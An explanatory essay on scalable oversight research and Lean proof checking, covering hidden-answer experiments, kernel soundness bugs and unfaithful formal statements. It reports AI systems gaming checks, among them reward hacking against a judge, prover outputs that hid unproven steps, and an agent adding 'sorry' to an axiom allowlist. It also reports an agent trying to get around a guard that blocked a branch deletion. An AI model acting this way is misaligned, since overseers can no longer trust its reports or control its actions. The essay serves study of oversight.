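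A recent theorem sounds more threatening. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be all three, under these definitions:

- An accurate system never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer.
- A trusted system is one that some group of people assume to be accurate.
- A human-level system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

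In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always gives some response, and always the same one to the same question. We can then write a program G that asks A whether G halts. If A answers yes, G runs forever; if A gives any other response, G halts. An accurate A can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. So G halts. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts, but A can't give that answer. A better system A′ can be built to handle G, but it will fail in the same way on a new program G′ that asks A′ instead.

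The definition of human-level is strict, since a system that fails on one such problem doesn't meet it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. If people trust Lean, their theorem applies to an AI that answers only when Lean has accepted a proof, but the only consequence is that the AI stays silent on a question people can answer themselves. Oversight has to deal with the opposite case, in which the AI has an answer and people can't tell whether it is right.

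## The case for mathematics as a laboratory for oversight methods

A third group of researchers uses mathematics to recreate that situation under controlled conditions. They give a capable model problems whose answers they know, hide the answers from a weaker judge, and see how well the judge does. They use mathematics for its known answers, so they needn't believe that proof checkers will ever supervise AI in other fields.

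### How the hidden-answer design works

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use a typical version of the design. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as the judge.) It works like this:

1. The researchers collect problems with known answers. Theirs resemble problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every answer is a whole number.
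2. A strong model writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem and the solution but not the answer key, and decides whether the final answer is right. It gives eight verdicts on each solution, and the share in favour is the reward, so six out of eight earns 0.75.
4. Training makes highly rewarded solutions more likely, while the judge stays the same.
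5. A program compares the final answers with the key. The researchers see the result, but it doesn't affect the reward.

Some studies leave out the training and only record how often the judge is right. Researchers test an oversight method such as debate by comparing scores with and without it.

The answer key matters because the reward alone can mislead. Suppose that at the start of training the judge accepts 700 of 1,000 solutions, and 650 of the 1,000 are correct. By the end it accepts 900, but only 600 are correct. Someone who saw only the acceptance rate rise from 70% to 90% would conclude that training was going well. Checking the solutions against the key would reveal reward hacking, because the model had got better at convincing the judge while getting worse at mathematics.

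Researchers withhold answers that would make training easier because oversight methods are meant for work that has no answer key, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents. As Kenton and colleagues point out, anyone who had the answers would train on them directly and wouldn't need a judge. But nobody can test a method properly on such work because, as a researcher who writes as juan v observes, we wouldn't know whether it had succeeded. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a practical version of this problem. If a system trained with such a method seems to be misbehaving, people must decide what to do without knowing whether the method has failed or the system has noticed something they missed. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty with a new kind of scan, so they test it on patients whose diagnosis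 a biopsy has already settled.

Researchers can also leak the answer key without showing it to either model. If they try twenty methods and report the one with the best score, they have used the key to choose, which they couldn't do on a question nobody can answer. Stopping training when accuracy peaks also uses the key. Most of the early experiments leaked the key in some way, which affects how much we can learn from them.

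### From sandwiching to answer keys

The design grew out of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, noted that the language model GPT-3 probably contained enough medical knowledge to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but tended to imitate them. She wanted researchers to practise getting the best performance from such models when the people training them had less knowledge. She proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable. For instance, people who can't program would try to train a coding model as well as expert engineers could. In the comments, she agreed that the experts should not take part in the training.

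Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, which have no exact rule for success. She thought the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero made a poor case study because winning or losing already gave it a perfect training signal. Mathematics problems with an answer key seem unsuitable for the same reason. The hidden-answer design avoids this problem by withholding the signal, so the difficulty is artificial.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned sandwiching into a protocol with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied with its performance. Experts then assess the result, and in the outer loop the researchers revise the method and try again. The goal is a method that works in the inner loop the first time, because no experts will be able to correct it when models surpass everyone. As a shortcut,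 researchers can replace the experts with a test whose answers are already known.

Bowman and colleagues tried this on exam questions from many subjects. Participants answered 57% correctly alone and 75% with help from a chat model, which scored at most 66% by itself. An earlier estimate for experts was 90%. When the participants' pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Without an answer key, the researchers would have seen the confidence but not the mistakes. Participants did see the correct answer after each question, though the researchers found little sign that this helped, as accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

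Experiments with people are slow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the non-experts with a weak model. They had a model at about the level of GPT-2 label examples, trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, and tested whether GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. They hoped that GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge and that even flawed labels would draw it out, but it could also have learned to copy the weak model's mistakes. Their tasks were language tests, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. They did not test mathematics, but later mathematics experiments used their measure of success.

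### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues' measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (M − B) / (C − B)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is (M − B)/(C − B), where M is the accuracy of the strong model trained with the oversight method, B is a baseline, and C is the accuracy of the strong model trained on ground truth. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's accuracy as B. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A PGR of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

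On the language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weak labels. In predicting people's preferences, the strong models usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues also tested using the true labels to decide when to stop training. On the language tests, stopping when true accuracy peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but they call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method. They did consult the ground truth many times while developing their methods, but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tests out of that process. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later traced the main limits, in theory, to the weak model's quality and the training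 objective, and also warned against training the strong model too long on weak labels.

A PGR depends on the baseline used. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap on their mathematics problems, using as their baseline the strong model trained on the judge's verdicts without debate. At their best points in training, that baseline scored 72.6%, debate scored 74.7% and training on the answer key scored 77.3%. The judge scored 66.7% on its own. If that score is the baseline, as it would be for Burns and colleagues, debate recovered about three quarters of the gap. The 45% is a better guide to what debate adds, since the larger figure includes what the judge's verdicts achieve without debate. But it is based on a gap of only 4.7 points, so an error of one point in debate's score would change the PGR by about 21 percentage points.

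The formula also assumes that training on ground truth gives the best possible result. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does not use a measure of this kind because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on all the problems, which would put the PGR above 100%.

### Early experiments on mathematics

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. An evaluator trained only on final answers learns to reward such solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared that kind of evaluator with one trained on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in 75,000 solutions. The step-by-step evaluator estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90,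 but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

In the test, a model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and each evaluator picked one. The evaluator trained with step-by-step supervision picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. On newer science and mathematics exams, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the evaluator trained on final answers.

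This is good evidence for checking steps, but it doesn't show that a weaker supervisor can oversee a stronger model, because the people labelling the steps could see the correct final answer. The researchers also used known answers to decide which solutions to show the labellers, favouring convincing ones with wrong answers. Later work removed the human labellers but relied on known answers even more. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), *Math-Shepherd* has a model continue a partial solution several times and scores the latest step by the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This is much cheaper than paying people, but it can't work on a question whose answer nobody knows.

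Sun and colleagues came closer to the real problem. They assumed that people can supervise easy problems reliably and hard ones not at all. MATH has five levels of difficulty, so they trained evaluators on levels 1 to 3 and used them to judge solutions at levels 4 and 5. When an evaluator helped choose among 1,024 solutions per problem from their larger model, accuracy on the 500 test problems reached 52.5%, compared with 46.0% for a majority vote among 256 solutions. They also used the evaluators to reward a smaller model during training. It reached 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels.

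The 34.0% is weaker evidence of progress on hard problems than it seems. Before this training the smaller model scored 28.8%, and most of the improvement came on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of roughly 260. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on a separate set of problems from all five levels, so they used answers to hard problems after all. Their results for choosing among solutions are more encouraging, because the evaluators helped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

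Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried another approach, prover–verifier games, on school arithmetic. They repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this aims at readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. Readable reasoning helps oversight only if the judge finds the errors in it.

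These problems have since become too easy for models. Kenton and colleagues, who used a harder set, note that in a similar study the model could already solve most MATH problems before training began. An oversight method can't improve much on a model that already gets nearly everything right.

### How the laboratory differs from the real problem

Cotra argued that if a method let people of varying skill match experts in several fields, without using the experts' knowledge, it would have a good chance of still working when models became slightly better than the experts. This is reasonable for small increases in ability. Elasky and colleagues, who tested debate on code and logic puzzles, are more cautious and call its transfer to work that is harder to check a hypothesis. Experiments in mathematics or code can better support such a hypothesis the more closely they resemble the work people will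 need to oversee.

Solutions to competition problems are short enough for a judge to read in full, whereas Burns and colleagues worry about a model that produces a million lines of complicated code. A method that helps a judge find a mistake on one page may not help it decide which of 20,000 pages to read.

Mathematical problems also have one right answer, and everyone agrees on what the question means. A commenter on Cotra's post compared the harder case, where people have to explain what they want, to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs. The commenter doubted that people have found a good solution to this problem in centuries. Experiments on mathematics can't show whether an oversight method would help with it, because nobody has to explain to the model what they want.

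A third difference is that the answer key usually covers only the final answer. If a judge rejects the solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, the scoring program counts this as a mistake, even though the judge was right about the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues avoid this conflict by telling the judge to consider only the final answer, but then the experiment doesn't measure whether the judge can recognize bad reasoning. Lean could provide a stricter key, since its kernel checks every step. But if the judge reads an argument in ordinary language, someone still has to confirm that the argument matches the Lean proof.

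Finally, the judge resembles the model it oversees much more than a person would resemble a superhuman system. Kenton and colleagues' judge and policy (the model in training) both come from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and the policy starts out slightly worse than the judge at the problems. Burns and colleagues think such resemblances could make results look too good. Future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and may easily copy human mistakes, while today's strong models have had little training in copying weak ones. Today's models have also been trained on text by people who can do the tasks, but no such text will exist for superhuman abilities. The resemblance could also make results look worse, since models from one family may share blind spots that a person wouldn't have. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise the strongest models to check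 whether the results are similar.

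## Whether the checker itself can be trusted

All three views assume that a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but checkers are written by people, who make mistakes. A prover that is better than they are at finding bugs might get a false theorem accepted without finding any flaw in mathematics. In the earlier bound on how often an accepted theorem misleads people, p is the chance of this, which could rise as provers improve.

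### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released the proof he had found with Claude. Nobody could referee it in the usual way. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines of code and no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

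Eight days earlier, on Xena, Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any collection of Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks on Alpöge's proof correspond to them:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
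4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The first question was unusually easy because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before anyone had a proof. The statement, which takes only a couple of lines of Lean, is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes s = 1, because the function is infinite there but Lean has to give it some value.

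Buzzard knew from Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the second question can be an obstacle, because he could compile that proof only on a borrowed machine. He had first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen it compile. The Riemann proof is longer, but many people had the hardware to compile it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, dozens of people had compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.

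A build can succeed without checking most of a project. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a verified C compiler into Lean. An audit found that the project's main file imported none of the translated modules, so a build that had appeared to cover the whole project had compiled only that file.

The third question matters because a library of 175,187 files could redefine a term somewhere, so that the final theorem looks right but means something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. Two tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the Mathlib files in the build matched the official ones byte for byte (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,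 2026).

For the fourth question, people exported the proof to a 62-gigabyte file of plain data. Nothing in that file runs, so malicious code in the Lean sources could not interfere with a program reading it. Several checkers then went through either the export or the compiled modules:

| Checker | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's own, in C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
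| nanoda | Independent, in Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | In Lean, following the official kernel closely | Accepted all modules, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | In Lean, with a proof that it is sound | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | con-leche translated into Rust | Accepted the export |

The theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition it uses. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

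The communities declared "full confidence" on 21 November, while some checks were still running. Maier reports that by the next morning the official kernel had replayed every module but had not finished a single run through the whole export, and that Buzzard was still waiting for comparator. A shorter proof soon made this gap matter less. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original. It proves the same five theorems, which are the Riemann hypothesis and four related results. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that comparator ran on it for five hours and that all six kernels in the run accepted it.

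On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several readers had told Vakil of problems that AI models had helped them find. Problems were to be expected, because Vakil had posted the draft a year earlier than planned. But if those readers had found none, mathematicians still wouldn't have known whether the draft was correct, and Conrad would have had to keep reading. It took about a day to learn whether the Lean proof was correct, provided the checkers work.

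### The false disproof of July 2026

Four months earlier, two of the checkers had failed. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

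*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains why the disproof was invalid. Lean lets users define a type in terms of other types, and the kernel handles some of these definitions by building an auxiliary type. If a parameter played no part in the type's data, it dropped out of the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. A malformed expression in that position could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows.

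Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report. They then made the kernel check more of what it had been assuming about such definitions. The disproof had sent a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's ordinary front end, which would have caught the malformed expression. Some people suggested also closing that route. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could still write compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions however they reach it.

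Nanoda's failure is more worrying for anyone who relies on several checkers. It inspected the expression that the kernel skipped, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. That bug already had a fix, but the version of nanoda that Kumar's repository passed was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, they both accept only one bad proof in a million. This calculation works for accidental errors, but a prover that looks for bugs can find one in each checker and write a proof that exploits both. A second checker therefore makes cheating harder, but not a thousand times less likely. It helps even less if it shares part of its design with the first. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the official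 kernel because its author had ported that part of the design.

In the blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubts that separate checkers are worth the trouble. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an unsound proof that a kernel had accepted. He prefers an older design, in which the programming language ensures that only a few basic rules can create a theorem, so the software needn't store proofs for later checking. He concedes that proof assistants of various designs have had soundness bugs, including Isabelle, which uses the design he prefers.

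De Moura's post-mortem, two days later, gives a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The AI found further mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. People went looking for these bugs, so Paulson may still be right about false proofs in ordinary use. But the results show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses. Stored proofs also let outsiders test the Riemann proof with programs that Lean's developers hadn't written.

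### Mistakes outside the kernel

A correct kernel protects people only if they see its real verdict. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a tiny bogus proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The trick exploits a bug outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version in which Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof. This was a good reason to check that proof with nanoda too, because nanoda is written in Rust and doesn't rely on that function.

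Research on AI provers has run into a similar problem. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested three models on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems in Lean, and on other tests. The researchers counted a proof as successful if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry` in it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appeared to solve 44 of the PutnamBench problems using a search method with 128 attempts per problem.

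The researchers then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had compiled. Of the 44 from DeepSeek's model, 19 depended on `sorryAx`, meaning they assumed a step without proving it. Many used a tactic called `apply?`, which under certain conditions leaves a gap without producing a visible `sorry`. No proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or the third model depended on `sorryAx`. DeepSeek's model had seemed to beat Goedel-Prover-V2-8B by 44 to 36, but after the audit it trailed by 25 to 36.

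Searching harder seems to have given the DeepSeek model more real and more false solutions in about the same proportion. With the search method, 43% of its successes failed the audit, compared with 44% (8 of 18) when it simply wrote 128 complete proofs per problem. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search. The kernel wasn't at fault, since Lean had recorded the missing step correctly, but the scoring program never checked that record.

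An agent with access to the files can also change the test. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated a theorem from quantum complexity theory into Lean. A script stopped the build whenever a theorem used an axiom that wasn't on an approved list. During an automated repair session, an agent added `sorry` to the approved list so that a failing check would pass. A separate audit found this 14 minutes later, and a further change restored the list and added a proof of the missing lemma.

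Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. He is well placed to notice such attempts, and he may well be right about kernel bugs. His remark is harder to apply to Lean as a whole, because nobody asked the DeepSeek model to use the `apply?` fault, although it may have stumbled on a pattern that earned reward rather than looked for one. The agent that edited the approved list didn't need a bug. For now, models seem more likely to bypass the kernel than exploit a bug in it, perhaps because bypassing it is easier.

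### What a verified checker still assumes

After the July bug, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and by December their public collection held 36. Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simple version of set theory. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but required too much bookkeeping to be practical. con-leche instead has a single proof that covers every run. de Moura reports that Claude wrote both the program and its proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

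The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and the objects of a type as members of the corresponding set. `False` is a type with no objects, so it corresponds to the empty set. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted this way. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The checker also uses about 30% fewer machine instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, so verifying it did not slow it down.

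By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency, so con-leche's proof has to assume that the set theory it uses is consistent. Few mathematicians would worry about this assumption. Hales, who says consistency and reliability are what matter to him in mathematics, finds some reassurance in Werner's work linking type theory to set theory. He also notes that type theory arose as a response to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, a set that can't be defined in type theory without a syntax error.

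The case for trusting Lean is especially strong for the Riemann hypothesis, because the hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, a statement about the sums of the divisors of whole numbers. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem connecting Lean with set theory covers statements of that sort.

The second assumption is that the official kernel was right to accept the proof of con-leche's correctness. This is less circular than it sounds, because one bug in the official kernel would not be enough to let a false theorem through. con-leche would also need a bug, and the official kernel would have to have accepted a faulty proof that con-leche had no such bug.

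con-leche also depends on the compiler that turns its code into a working program and on the software that the program uses as it runs, such as the routines for arithmetic with very large numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and a tool called Aeneas to prove in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof would have trouble passing both.

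The checks also depend on Claude in a way that no theorem about con-leche removes. Claude helped find the Riemann proof, wrote con-leche, and ran the commands when Sutherland and Rubinstein did their checks using Claude Code. This would be a poor arrangement if Claude were hostile, but it is acceptable because the results don't depend on Claude's word. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for checking it, and anyone can run nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, on their own machine. People can also keep improving their checkers and retesting the published proof, which can't adapt in response. A supervisor who had to approve a model's work within seconds would have neither of these advantages.

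### An experiment that trusts no component

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026), a software engineer at the German company secunet, describes trying to build a whole verification system on the assumption that the AIs writing it may cheat. The work concerns solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of conditions can all be true together. A solver that answers yes can give an example, but if it answers no, which might mean that a system cannot be attacked in a certain way, there is nothing to inspect unless it also supplies a certificate.

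Here is a small case, in which x and y are each true or false:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x were false, the first condition would require y to be true and the second would require y to be false. So x must be true. But then the third condition requires y to be true and the fourth requires y to be false, so the four conditions can't all hold. A certificate lists these two steps and names the conditions each one uses, so the checker doesn't have to search.

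AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, including over 87,000 lines of Rust for the main checkers. Philipp reviewed only the specifications, and after that review the agents working from them were not allowed to change them. For nearly every kind of certificate, separate agents wrote two checkers, one in the proof assistant Isabelle and one in Rust, each with a proof that it is sound. No agent's evidence about its own work counted, so a different agent reran all the tests before accepting any work.

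The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers that arose in verifying 20 programs. Those programs were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result doesn't show how the system would do on other people's software. The mistakes that came to light are more informative, because in each case the agents' own tests had passed:

- One component checked that questions had reached the solver with their meaning intact. It reported full success in all six rounds of review, but four of the six reviews found faults in its rules, including one that let a false claim pass as certified.
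- A reviewer made 18 deliberate changes to a program that reads input files. The agents' tests missed 15 of them, three of which could have led to false results.
- In another test, a version of a checker with its exit commands swapped still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The proof had covered the decision but not the step that reported it.

Philipp then tested the system by attacking it. Agents told to deceive it mostly refused or stopped, so he used a prepared list of attacks. The checkers rejected every false certificate. The tools that enforced the rules on agents did much worse and had six gaps. One tool blocked changes to a specification through a file editor but allowed the same changes through a shell command. All seven kinds of empty test got through, including one that compared a file with itself.

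Philipp closed these gaps, and the same attacks then failed, though new variants might succeed. The guards also run under the same user account as the agents, so a determined agent could disable them. Even during legitimate work, the coordinating agent tried to get past a guard that had stopped it from deleting a leftover branch of the code. It tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission system blocked it.

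The project found faults in checkers that people already use. One of them, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads 010 as 8. Given the conditions "x₈ is true" and "x₁₀ is false", with the second written as −010, it treats them as contradictory and accepts a proof that they can't both hold. Philipp's verified checkers read the number as 10 and reject the proof.

Those same checkers correctly accepted a misleading proof from a new solver called Sundance. Sundance ignores commands that specify which conditions belong together, so it merged conditions from separate questions, found that they conflicted, and produced a valid proof of the conflict. The proof was misleading because none of the original questions combined those conditions.

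## Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Sundance's proof was valid, but it proved a different statement from the one people meant. Mathematicians run the same risk with every formal statement, because the kernel checks a proof only against the statement it is given. Miranda's division of labour leaves the statement to people, which works as oversight only if that work stays small enough for them to do carefully.

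### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

On Xena, Buzzard gives a natural-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that amounts to this:

```
def FermatDraft : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean compiles this without an error, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The version given earlier avoids this by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0.

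Nobody could prove the false version, and a capable prover would probably find the counterexample at once. The mistake would waste some time, but nobody would believe they had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone remembers to exclude zero and also means to add the condition a < c, which any solution would have to satisfy, but types c < a by accident. The theorem becomes trivial, because aⁿ alone is greater than cⁿ. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines and report success just as it would for a proof of the intended theorem. Here the short proof would reveal the mistake, but for a less famous problem, people may not know how long the proof should be.

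Mistakes in both directions are common even when experts review the statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of which state open problems. Reviewers with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve each contribution, yet contributors have since corrected 291 unfaithful statements. An audit of one fixed set of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Four of these were impossible to prove as written, three were weaker than intended, and the other seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original problems.

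An error rate of 3% among formal statements can lead to a much higher rate among accepted proofs. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 open problems are too easy as stated. A prover solves all 30 but only 25 of the other 970, which is about the rate at which DeepMind's system solved Erdős problems. More than half of its 55 proofs are then for misstated problems. This fits what the collection's maintainers see when they regularly run AI provers on it, since the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly reveal unfaithful statements. If a stronger prover solved 485 of the 970, the share would drop below 6%. An unexpected proof is therefore most suspect when the problem is at the limit of what the prover can do.

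Sometimes a mistake in the formal statement happens to be harmless. Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove Erdős problem 124 from a statement in the collection that mistakenly included an extra assumption. The assumption made the theorem weaker than intended, but the proof did not use it.

### How much there is to read

Some statements need very little checking. *OEIS Open* points out that conjectures about integer sequences mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so there are few definitions to get wrong. The Riemann hypothesis needs more advanced definitions, but Mathlib already had them, along with the statement itself.

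OpenAI also took the statement of its Navier–Stokes theorem almost unchanged from *Formal Conjectures*. Even so, many people think OpenAI solved the wrong problem. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and OpenAI proved the two in which an outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people have the versions without a force in mind, and the subtitle of Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) calls the proof's route to the prize a "controversial loophole". The loophole was already in the English statement, so a more careful translation into Lean would not have removed it.

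Checking a formal statement takes much more reading when Mathlib lacks the definitions it uses. The Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean version of the statement alone relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups is a still better test, because it has a proof. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another and each can be undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The theorem lists every finite simple group, and these are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof filled roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by people, produced a Lean version of about 43.1 million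 lines in 24 days.

The top level of the statement can be very short. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the theorem in an earlier version of Lean, without the proof: any finite simple group belongs to at least one of four classes, which are the cyclic groups of prime order, the simple alternating groups, the groups of Lie type and the sporadic groups. This takes a few seconds to read, but almost all of the content is in the definitions of the four classes. The sporadic groups are 26 exceptions that fit into no infinite family, and the largest of them, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

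The file with the statement that Axiom proved imports over 250,000 lines of code. Buzzard counts about 5,600 of them as crucial because they contain the relevant definitions. As of November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Those definitions are in Tau Ceti, a library in which AI writes and reviews all the code, while people write the plans and the rubrics that the reviewers follow.

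The proof is nearly 8,000 times as long as the definitions, so people have to check only a small fraction of the total. But a specialist checking one line of the definitions every two minutes would still need almost five working weeks.

### A proof as evidence for its definitions

Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for these definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is a good argument, although it sounds circular. Suppose the definition of M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, contained a typo and described some other group. The real M₁₁ would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. Similarly, an accepted proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is evidence that the formal statement excludes zero.

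The argument works only for mistakes that make the theorem false. If the definition of "sporadic" were so broad that it included every group with more than 10⁵⁰ elements, the real groups would all still be on the list, so the theorem would be true and easier to prove. But it would no longer rule out an undiscovered simple group of that size. A proof also wouldn't reveal an entry that isn't a finite simple group, because a theorem in van Doorn's form guarantees only that every finite simple group is on the list.

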